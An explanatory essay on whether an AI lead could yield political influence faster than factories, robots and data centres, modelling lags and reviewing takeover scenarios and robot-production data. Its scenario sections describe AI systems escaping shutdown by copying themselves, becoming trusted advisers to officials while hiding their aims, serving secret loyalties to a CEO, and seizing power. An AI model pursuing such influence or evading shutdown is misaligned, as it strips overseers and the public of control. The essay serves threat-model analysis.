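# How fast an AI lead could become political influence, compared with building factories and weapons

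## What does it mean to compare the speed of politics with the speed of construction?

A developer or country has an AI lead of six months if its nearest rival needs six months to match what the leader's systems can do today. Researchers who worry about concentrated power have asked what the leader could do before its lead runs out. It could use the AI for physical buildout, meaning the construction of factories, robots, weapons, data centres and power supply. Or it could seek political influence, meaning the ability to change what voters, officials or governments decide, with or without holding office.

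Some writers on AI expect an AI lead to produce political influence much faster than it produces factories or weapons. A model that argues well is software, so its owner can run many thousands of copies in existing data centres and reach people through the phones, inboxes and social networks they already use. Persuasion can therefore start on the day the model works. A weapons plant, however good its design, still needs a site, machine tools, workers and a power connection. The strongest version of the argument adds that governments already own armies, police forces and large budgets, and can order existing factories to change what they make. Anyone who can steer a government can use all of these without having to build them.

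The usual reply is that changing minds is only the first step towards power. A convinced voter can do little before polling day, and a convinced minister still has to persuade the cabinet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more general version of this point, which it calls "asymmetric acceleration". AI may speed up technology a great deal, but human thought and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. In the paper's thought experiment, the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its usual dates, but every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but the speed of human thought and fixed schedules would still hold decisions back. The paper is concerned with bad decisions made in a hurry rather than bids for power, but the same delays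 would slow anyone who tried to use politics to achieve something quickly.

### Five stages, five lags

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "influence" as a single event. Splitting it into stages helps, because each stage has its own lag (the time between starting an action and its first usable result).

1. Reaching people. Messages can go out within hours, but people have to notice them, and nobody reads more than so many in a day.
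2. Changing their opinions. One conversation may take ten minutes. The lag that matters is longer, because a shift that fades by next week is worth little to someone who needs a vote in the autumn.
3. Gaining office, or a leader's ear. Elections come on fixed dates. Advisers earn trust when their advice turns out well, and it takes time to find out whether it did.
4. Changing a decision. The person who now agrees usually needs the agreement of others, such as a legislature, a coalition partner or a court.
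5. Having the decision carried out. Agencies write rules, hire staff and sign contracts. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month fictional forecast of an AI race, have the Pentagon buying more from the leading company in late 2026 and then waiting on its own bureaucracy and procurement rules to put the systems to use.

AI speeds up some of these more than others. Reaching people and arguing with them is mostly cognitive work, which AI can supply in bulk. It could also draft the bill and the regulations overnight. But working faster would not let it move an election date or make a committee chair trust an adviser she has just met.

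Not every route passes through all five. Someone who already advises a president can skip public opinion and start at the decision. This is one reason why even good evidence about voters answers only part of the question.

### Adding up the lags

The simplest useful model is a sum. Where each stage has to wait for the one before it, the total time is

T = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ,

where the L's are the lags of the stages that this particular route requires. The holder of a lead of length D finishes in time if T is less than D.

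Suppose, as an invented example, that reaching people takes one week, changing their opinions three weeks, gaining a leader's ear three months, changing the decision four months and carrying it out three months. The total is about eleven months. A superb persuader who could do the first two steps in an afternoon would cut the total to about ten months, still far too long for a six-month lead. If the same actor already had a leader's ear, the total would be seven months. If an emergency also cut the decision from four months to two weeks, the total would be three and a half months, which is within the lead.

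So the gain from better persuasion depends almost entirely on how much of the delay was due to persuasion. Speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. The total delay also can't be shorter than its longest necessary stage. If one such stage takes eight months, a six-month lead is too short, however quickly the other stages go.

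The model is crude in a few important ways. Stages can overlap, as when a company lobbies legislators while its advertisements run, and the total time then depends on the longest series of delays that must follow one another rather than the sum of all delays. Some delays can also pass before the lead begins, as when a firm has already spent years getting to know the officials it will later need. And perhaps not everything has to finish during the lead. A law that passes in month five still binds people in month seven, although by then rivals with equally good AI can try to undo it.

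Construction time is calculated the same way, with permits, sites, machines and workers in place of voters and committees. People often confuse whether politics is faster than construction with whether it is fast enough to produce influence before the AI lead ends. If a weapons plant takes two years and the political route takes eleven months, politics is much faster, but the influence still comes five months after a six-month lead has ended.

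Slow procedure also hinders anyone trying to stop the leader. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law in the leader's favour probably needs about as long to pass one against it. In *AI 2027*, the trailing US companies demand immediate regulation to slow the leader, but they are too late because the leader already has the president's support.

### How long is a lead?

The comparison also depends on D, the length of the lead. Most political delays would hardly matter with a lead of five years, but almost nothing in government could move in time with a lead of two weeks. Six months is a sensible yardstick between the two. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind, and China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by the autumn of 2027. Defence officials in the story consider whether "a six-month AI lead" would be enough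 to leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwarfare.

The real leads of late 2026 look shorter, at least among the top companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174, against a previous best of 169. About a week later Epoch found OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it, and the two share the top of the index in the tests by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

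We can roughly estimate how much time that five-point jump represented from Epoch's cybersecurity version of the index. According to the October *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best cybersecurity score among closed models, those whose developers keep the parameters private, rose from 165 in April to 171 by October, or about a point a month. If the general index moves at a similar rate, Fable 5.2 was some five months ahead of the earlier record. Yet OpenAI caught up in about a week, presumably because it had been training its next model all along. Converting a gap in scores into months at the average rate of progress can therefore badly overstate how long the gap will last.

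Even the order of the leading models depends on who measures it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked it first on 206 professional tasks. A model can also lead in one skill and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that OpenAI's earlier model was two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. None of these rankings measures persuasive or political skill. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government out of their test because they chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most.

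Gaps between groups of developers are wider. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, six to seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity, but they warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The hardware gap between countries is larger still. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Six months is thus a generous estimate of a leading US company's lead over its closest competitor, and a fair estimate of the closed models' lead over the open ones.

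Public releases may also be a poor guide to what the companies have. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Anthropic was ahead in private, since OpenAI and Google may have had unreleased models just as good. A private lead could be much longer than the public one, or there could be none.

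A company can also choose to give up some of its lead. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that at the start of December Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by six weeks. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors. If a company with a six-month lead waited 90 days and its rivals did not, it would lose about half its lead.

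One serious objection to counting leads in months is that, if AI speeds up AI research, a month near the end brings far more progress than a month at the start. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, the leading company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead would correspond to more than eight years of progress at the old rate. An AI with that advantage might be able to persuade people in ways that no rival system could. But the extra capability mainly shortens the stages that AI can accelerate. It doesn't bring forward an election due in ten months, so calendar time seems the right unit for the political lags.

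### Who holds the lead

A company, a government and an AI system acting for itself would each start at a different point in the sequence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes part of this distinction by listing takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate dangers.

A company starts with money, customers and perhaps a product that people already consult every day. With these, it can reach people at almost no cost. But it lacks formal authority, the legal right to make decisions that others must follow, so it has to work through people who have it.

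A government starts with that authority. At home, it can often skip to the stage of making a decision, or even of carrying one out, though it may depend on a private company for the AI. A government can also extend a lead by giving orders. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House draws up plans to seize the data centres of trailing companies and give them to the leader, which would raise the leader's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Abroad, a government has no such authority and must go through roughly the same steps as a company, though its diplomats and spies can help.

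An AI system acting for itself has no vote, legal standing or office, and if its aims differ from those of its owners, it must also avoid discovery. Its advantage is its access to decision-makers. In *AI 2027*, the leading company consults its own model more and more on strategy as the model builds up a good record on short-term decisions. A system in that position could influence powerful people before it had tried to persuade any voters. It would still depend on those people to act and to keep trusting it.

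For all three, gaining influence does not guarantee keeping it. When the lead ends, rivals have equally persuasive AI, which can argue people out of the opinions that the leader's AI argued them into. Fixed-term appointments, signed contracts and statutes do not depend on the lead in the same way. A company that gets a sympathetic regulator appointed in month five still has that regulator in month seven. A five-point swing in the polls helps the company only to the extent that it lasts until people vote.

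## How do AI takeover scenarios describe the speed of gaining political influence?

Nobody has yet seen an AI system, or a person who controls one, take over a government. The only month-by-month timelines come from scenarios, which are fictional histories that researchers write to work out how one event might lead to the next. These are informed guesses. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, but Kokotajlo and his co-writers consider their forecast for 2027 and later much less grounded than the earlier part. Still, the writer of a dated scenario has to decide how long each political step takes and whether robots and weapons come before or after it.

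### Early accounts without dates

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea of AI takeover to a wide readership, puts the phases of a takeover in order but gives no timeline for them. Its list of six skills that could each give an AI great power includes "social manipulation", hacking and technological research. An AI that was good enough at social manipulation could use other people's resources by recruiting human helpers or talking a government into a policy. Bostrom's AI does most of this in secret until it is strong enough to act openly. It is working towards a "decisive strategic advantage", which *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* explains as humans being unable to stop the AI from doing as it wishes.

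Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected AI persuasion tools to improve gradually and slowly, and defences to improve along with them, so that public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He still thought a small decline mattered, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and deal with the dangers of AI. He also argued that it may become too late to reduce the risk long before anyone seizes power, and that this earlier date is the one to worry about.

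That last idea is useful for reading the later scenarios, since most of them contain two quite different lengths of time. The first is the time until nobody can realistically undo the new influence, and the second is the time until somebody wins office or uses force.

### An AI that becomes everyone's adviser

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 in October 2027 to keep using an AI that some of the company's researchers suspect of working against them. Its successor, Agent-5, arrives in November (in the chapter "Superhuman Politicking") and first wins over the committee. The members need little persuading because they had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only three months behind. They give Agent-5 more autonomy, including the job of lobbying the US government for the company.

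In the scenario AI 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to an AI called Agent-5 in December 2027, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months, it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The narrator later says that December, only a month or so after Agent-5 was first switched on, was probably the last month in which humans had any real chance of keeping control.

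The physical part of the story takes much longer. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AIs convince Beijing of the same about the US. Both governments set up special economic zones, waive the usual rules there, and fill them with factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The two countries agree to a sham peace in 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone. Counting from November 2027, influence over most senior officials takes less than six months, mass production of robots about a year, and the takeover more than two and a half years.

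AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so its Agent-5 relies on ordinary lobbying and office politics, done very well. According to the scenario, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to accept in full, because typical lobbyists do not become daily advisers to most of a government within a few months. Officials adopt Agent-5 quickly because it is extremely useful. It works at a hundred times human speed and gives better advice than anyone else. Its political influence follows from that adoption. Formal procedures slow things down even in this story. New medicines go through the US drug regulator faster than ever before, but the process is still "excruciatingly slow".

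### A chief executive who waits for an election

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner published with the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes a human gaining power. It keeps the pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same nonprofit. By July 2027, the head of the leading AI company fears that the government is about to push him aside. In August, he secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself.

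The CEO's visible influence then shrinks when the president creates an oversight committee by executive order, on which the CEO has one vote among several. Early in 2028 the committee, under the AI's influence, lobbies for all US computing power to go into a single project. The president agrees and effectively shuts down the rival projects using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry. The CEO thus gets rid of his American competitors in five to eight months, without holding any office or winning over any voters.

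The public part of his rise is slower. During 2028 the AI writes his speeches, tells him what to post, and boosts favourable stories about him on social media. In November a politician with close ties to him wins the presidential election and then makes him a special adviser. He replaces the president's other advisers one by one with people loyal to him. The election comes fifteen months after his secret move of August 2027, and the inauguration about seventeen months after. By then there are robot factories, and the military's new autonomous weapons contain hidden weaknesses that he could probably use for a coup. He doesn't attempt one because he is already getting what he wants.

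Kastner's timing is lucky for the CEO. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project considered what would happen if real events kept moving at roughly 65 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. That scenario came out in April 2025, and the CEO makes his move 28 months later. At 65 per cent of the speed, he would make it after about 43 months, in November 2028, the month of the presidential election. The next one would then be four years away. He could try to win over the new president instead, but that plan would have a different lag. Because election dates are fixed and AI progress can slip by a year or more, the wait for an election could be a few weeks or nearly four years for the same AI, depending on when it arrived.

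### Two scenarios from 2026

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, describes the fastest gain in political influence. In this scenario, three US companies are about a month apart in AI development, and the US government orders one of them to shut down its misaligned AI, Agent-4. On 5 November 2027, copies of Agent-4 appear all over the internet. It contacts political leaders in several dozen countries, offers to help them stand up to the United States, and hints to some that it could also help their careers. By the end of the month, more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, are using it for minor tasks. As tensions rise, many countries put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. On 4 December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates,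 and by the end of the year the United States and China have signed a treaty restricting AI. The treaty comes about eight weeks after Agent-4's first message, while manufacturing enough of the special chips the treaty requires takes almost a year.

The United States responds just as quickly. It threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4 and offers 15 per cent of its own AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. All of its closest allies accept the offer. Agent-4 now has a dozen host countries but also faces a hostile coalition. The AIs on its side put their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent, so they settle for a deal.

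Kokotajlo found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took it seriously because similar upheavals often happen in his team's tabletop exercises. But the exercises may be biased towards speed, because a player who speaks for a whole government doesn't need a cabinet, a legislature or a coalition partner to agree.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*, appeared on 9 July 2026 and is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan also involves more openness from AI companies and spreading power over more companies and countries. The political process is slow and public. In an interview with Kokotajlo produced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the US president's decision comes in 2028 or 2029. The technology for the two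 countries to check each other's data centres would take another one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario. The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, and the team puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought even this expected too much of politicians, because by 2028 they would have to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, and most treat the two as separate. The commenter thought a frightened government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, since the simplest answer tends to win an election campaign. If so, political pressure could quickly produce a drastic decision, but perhaps not the one the owner of the leading AI wanted.

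In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo agreed that the speed of human thought limits how fast society changes, but he expects AI assistants to speed up that change. The change would feel very fast to people but very slow to the AIs.

### Coups in a different order

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyzes how a small group could use AI to seize power, with short illustrative stories, most of which have no dates. The main risk it describes is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation every ruler now needs. A leader might command an AI workforce that obeys only him, an AI might be secretly loyal to one person, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

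In one scenario, a head of state brings all advanced AI development into a new agency and reserves for himself an AI that is the best political strategist in the country. His party wins landslides. He prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack that everyone blames on a foreign power, takes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. He needs no robots to do this, but he has to wait for at least one election.

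In another scenario, the factories come first and political influence hardly matters. A company automates its own work, earns and raises trillions of dollars, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The CEO orders the robots to make an army of small drones only when the government tries to break up the company.

Forethought also describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three work only after the armed forces have widely deployed autonomous weapons, so the plotter has to wait for others to buy and build them. The fourth is a secret weapons build-up like the one in the drone story.

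| Scenario | Who gains influence | Political means | Time it takes | Before or after robots and weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | An AI | Recruits helpers, persuades states | No dates | Mostly before, in secret |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 essay | Users of persuasion tools | Slow change in public reasoning | Gradual, no dates | Needs neither |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | An AI | Lobbies and advises officials | Under 6 months to reach most senior officials | Before; mass robot production by end of 2028 |
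| AI Futures Project, CEO scenario | A company head | Lobbying, publicity, a friendly president | 5–8 months to remove rivals; 15 to the election | Rivals go before; the election comes alongside |
| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | An AI | Offers help to dozens of governments | Weeks to gain a dozen hosts; about 8 weeks to a treaty | Before new chips; uses weapons that already exist |
| Forethought, executive coup | A head of state | Elections, prosecutions, emergency powers | No dates; at least one election | Needs neither |
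| Forethought, drone army | A company head | Almost none | No dates | After factories |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | US and Chinese governments | A negotiated agreement | Decision in 2028 or 2029, then years of work | Before most of the robot growth |

The agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the eight come from one small organisation, and its 2025 and January 2026 scenarios share a calendar and even some characters. Kastner and Veld both deliberately kept the dates of *AI 2027*, Kastner to make his story concrete and Veld because changing too many things at once would have made his analysis less clear. The three stories in which political influence grows quickly in late 2027 therefore amount to a single forecast.

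### What the quick stories assume

The people and systems that gain influence fastest usually start close to power. By the time Agent-5 exists, its company has been a Pentagon contractor for about a year and shares a management committee with the government. Kastner's CEO has weekly briefings with officials. Forethought's head of state is already in office. These characters don't have to spend time getting a leader to listen, which would probably take an outsider most of a six-month lead. Agent-4 in Veld's story is the exception, since it writes to foreign leaders who have never dealt with it. But it is already world-famous, and it offers them something they badly want and can't get elsewhere without depending on the United States.

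Competition with China also makes officials hurry. When China asks for a pause in *AI 2027*, the company's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he nods. In Kastner's story, the rival CEOs warn that the leading AI may have hidden loyalties, but nobody in government will consider doing without the most powerful system while China is close behind. In *AI 2040*, the race goes away and the political timetable stretches to years.

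Kastner assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, because a single group finds it harder to act against everyone else when other teams are close behind. The CEO in his scenario is three to six months ahead, but the path to the presidency takes fifteen months, which at first seems far too long for a lead of that size.

Rivals reach each of the CEO's capabilities three to six months late, and by then he has better ones. The gap never closes as long as he improves at least as fast as they do. He also uses his first political success to shut down his American rivals, so none of them can overtake him. The outcome therefore depends on the five to eight months he needs to turn the government against them. Forethought similarly lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors and buying more chips as ways for the front-runner to extend a temporary advantage.

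The scenarios' accounts of how fast a company gains political influence are probably the part that fits the end of 2026 least well. In November, OpenAI matched Anthropic's record within about a week. A company whose rivals catch up that fast has no time to persuade a government to close those rivals down, unless its private lead is much longer than its public one. Veld's scenario, with three companies a month apart, looks closer to the real situation. In it, the government chooses which company survives. It picks the one whose AI seems more trustworthy and gives it most of the leader's computing power.

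### Politics as a way to get factories

In several of these scenarios, political influence is a means of getting factories. Agent-5 needs governments to create the special economic zones, waive the rules and let it direct the building work. Two years later, when the robot economy has filled its zones, the AI uses its hold over government and media to get permission to expand into places where people live. The CEO in Kastner's scenario gets his robot factories in the same kind of zones.

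In these scenarios, an AI that still depends on humans to run power stations and make chips would use its political influence to have people build the machines that make it less dependent on them.

When a company seeks political influence before it builds, the two delays add up, although the influence can also shorten construction. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant takes 24 months to build, including 12 for permits and a power connection. If the company takes four months to persuade the government to waive the permits and give it priority for power, it would finish in 16 months instead of 24. Either way, the plant would not be ready within a six-month lead. But the company might have the government's approval by then, and that approval could remain in force after the lead ended.

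The drone-army story reverses this order, with money and factories coming first and political power following from them. The builder can proceed without permission until somebody objects, but has to wait for construction.

### Could an AI do what Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did?

The scenarios assume that a sufficiently clever adviser can steer politics on purpose. One argument is that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each took control of a large state with only human abilities, so an AI slightly better at politics than the best humans should be able to help someone do the same. It could advise many ambitious people in many countries and put more effort into those who get ahead, without having to hypnotise a population. A dictator could then order his subjects to build whatever the AI needs, much as Stalin ordered his to build an atomic bomb.

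Some who argue this way think an AI could gain power sooner through research than through politics, for example by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. They see the dictators as examples of the least a superintelligence could do, even without new technology.

Sceptics reply that if there were a reliable trick for gaining power, somebody would already be using it, because so many people are looking for one. Easy profits in the stock market vanish for the same reason. People also adapt. The same attack can work repeatedly on a computer with a security flaw, but rivals, journalists and police notice when something strange is going on and change what they do. Even the dictators had to work within limits set by their armies, parties and economies, which makes it doubtful that anyone can steer a large group reliably. The best answer to this is that the dictators had enough control to get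 the weapons built, even though their subjects did not do everything they wanted.

A deeper objection is that extraordinary political talent may not exist apart from the circumstances that reward it. Lenin failed for years until the First World War broke the Russian state, and without the war few people would now know his name. Proponents of the historical argument answer that an AI can also fail for years, and that backing many people at once makes it more likely that one of them gets lucky. They add that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans long before they carried them out. Such open ambition is rare in the general population and common among dictators, which suggests, but only weakly, that deliberate effort helps. Measuring how much ambition helps would also require counting the equally ambitious people who failed, most of whom are forgotten.

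In all three careers, the last step to power was quick but followed long preparation. Bonaparte returned to France from Egypt in October 1799 and seized power a month later, but he was already a celebrated general. Lenin returned to Russia in April 1917 and took power less than seven months later, with a party he had been building for more than a decade. Hitler had led his party for over eleven years when he became chancellor in January 1933. An AI with a six-month lead might have time for the last step, but only if the earlier work had already been done.

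It would also need the crisis to come at the right time. If crises that an outsider could exploit arrive at random, at a rate of λ per year in each country, then the chance of at least one among n countries during a lead of D years is

P = 1 − e^(−nλD).

If each country has one such crisis every ten years, the chance of one occurring in a given country during a six-month lead is 5 per cent. Across twenty countries, the chance of at least one crisis rises to about 63 per cent, which is the strongest argument for spreading the effort widely. Backing more people in the same country doesn't raise the chance of a crisis, only the chance that one of them is well placed when it comes.

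The numbers are invented, and the formula treats crises as independent, although wars and financial crashes often hit many countries together. A bigger problem for the AI is that a crisis in a small state with no chip factories and a weak army would not give it much. With a six-month lead, its prospects depend on the chance that a crisis hits one of the few countries that could build what it needs, and that it already has someone there whom it can help.

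## How long do factories, robots and weapons take to build?

In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In their Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that real factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in all of 2025. They ask how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that buyers wanted as many as anyone could make.

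The table gives their figures for 2025, with the doubling time (how long yearly output takes to double) over the previous three years.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

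The six-month figure for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Output is easy to double when it starts at a few hundred robots, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity because the machines can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more because customers already use those robots for inspection and security.

### The wait for a factory

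Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Assembling cars is fairly similar to assembling humanoid robots, so Denain and Rivière take six to nine months as the best case for a new robot factory in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there takes six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles.

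On these figures, a company that broke ground on the first day of a six-month lead would, at best, get its first robots at about the time the lead ended. The number of factories is less of a problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Large economies can find the 40,000 or so people needed to build those plants and the 40,000 to 120,000 needed to run them.

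Parts become a problem later. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. If all the suitable high-precision reducers now made went into humanoids, they would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, 30 times as many as were built in 2025. Most other parts are far more plentiful. Reducer factories don't need the ultra-clean rooms of a chip plant, and Denain and Rivière think they could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

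Denain and Rivière's main estimate assumes that the surge comes at the end of 2027 and that manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, three years after the surge, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, factories take about one year to reach a rate of 12 million robots a year. If those robots are humanoids, that is a higher rate than Denain and Rivière think likely after three years.

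Part of the gap arises because Denain and Rivière deliberately assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that help to build other robots. In *AI 2027* a superintelligence is in charge, and it might order every machine on the first day and lose no time to bad planning. Suppliers would still have to make the machines, and somebody would have to install and test them, so a superintelligence seems more likely to cut a nine-month factory build to five or six months than to a few weeks.

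### How fast production grew in wartime

War is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government wants as much of a product as industry can make. Denain and Rivière compare the yearly growth factor of output before and after each shock. A factor of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column gives the doubling time in months, 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where g is the growth factor after the shock.

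| Product | Yearly growth factor before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
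| First-person-view drones worldwide, since 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière's range seems to rest on three cases, aircraft and the two kinds of tank, in which the growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. The same rise today would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for drones, arms and wheeled robots, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds. The rubber figure looks so high because the industry started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to build with enormous government funding.

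These comparisons could be wrong in either direction. Robots that can replace most manual workers would be worth more to investors than tanks were, so private investment might grow faster. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and a company that leads in AI can't do that by itself.

Even the fastest growth rate in the table allows only about one doubling in six months. Artillery shell production took well over a year to double, even though shells are much simpler than robots and two rich allies badly wanted them.

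### Why the first months matter most

A simple formula combines the wait for new capacity with the growth that follows it:

output = starting output × 2^((t − lag) / doubling time),

where t is the number of months since the decision to expand. The formula applies once t is greater than the lag. Until then output stays where it started, apart from whatever existing factories can add with extra shifts.

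Take a lag of 9 months and a doubling time of 12. At month 6 output is unchanged. At month 24 the exponent is (24 − 9)/12 = 1.25, and output is about 2.4 times the starting level. Changing the two inputs gives these multiples of the starting output:

| Lag | Doubling time | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 6 months | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
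| None | 12 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Halving the doubling time makes a big difference after two years but none after six months. When a lead is short, the lag matters more than the doubling time. A developer that has to build in the West, with the 24-month lag in the last row, gets nothing extra for two years.

The formula gives the rate of production, but an army fights with its whole stock of weapons, which grows more slowly. In the first row, the factories have made as much by month 24 as they would have made in about 33 months at the original rate. Two years of urgent expansion would therefore produce only about 37 per cent more robots or weapons in total than no expansion.

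### Data centres, power and chips

A leading developer would also want more computing power, which means more data centres. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs around two years of construction, but Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. So a company can sometimes add computing power within a six-month lead, although Colossus 1 was much smaller than the sites now being built.

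GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, based on Epoch AI's tracking, that gigawatt AI data centers take from just over a year to about 43 months to go from construction to operation. A gigawatt is about as much power as the city of Seattle uses on average. When Epoch AI estimates a site's dates from satellite pictures, it allows 150 days between the finished roof and the first operation for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks.

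Getting electricity to a data centre usually takes longer than constructing the building. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) puts typical data-centre construction at 18 to 36 months and work on the power grid at 5 to 10 years. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) compared ways to power data centres in the United States. They assume 24 months for a private solar plant with batteries and 40 to 42 months for a gas plant, including 36 months for delivery of the turbine. For a grid connection they assume 30 to 60 months, depending on the state, but they inferred this from how long power plants wait to connect because they had no direct measure for data centres.

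Those waiting times have more than doubled since 2008. *Queued Up* (2025), from the US national laboratory Berkeley Lab, found that a typical power plant completed in 2024 took 55 months to get from its connection request to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a recent improvement, with the median wait falling from 5.5 years to 4.8 years, or about 58 months, for plants that started up in the first half of 2026. Large transformers can take up to four years to arrive, roughly twice as long as in 2021, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026).

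Builders already pay to avoid these delays. Newkirk and colleagues valued the computing lost while chips wait for power at $2.40 per chip per hour, the going rental price. Solar with batteries is rarely the cheapest source of electricity, but when they included this loss, a version that avoids converting the current became the cheapest choice in 85 per cent of US locations because it is ready soonest. The fastest of the ordinary options still takes two years.

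More money doesn't always shorten the wait for equipment, because many buyers are ordering at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025. It also expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to last until at least the end of 2027. New chip plants take years to build, whereas training a new AI model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A rival could therefore train several new models before a leader's new plant produced any chips.

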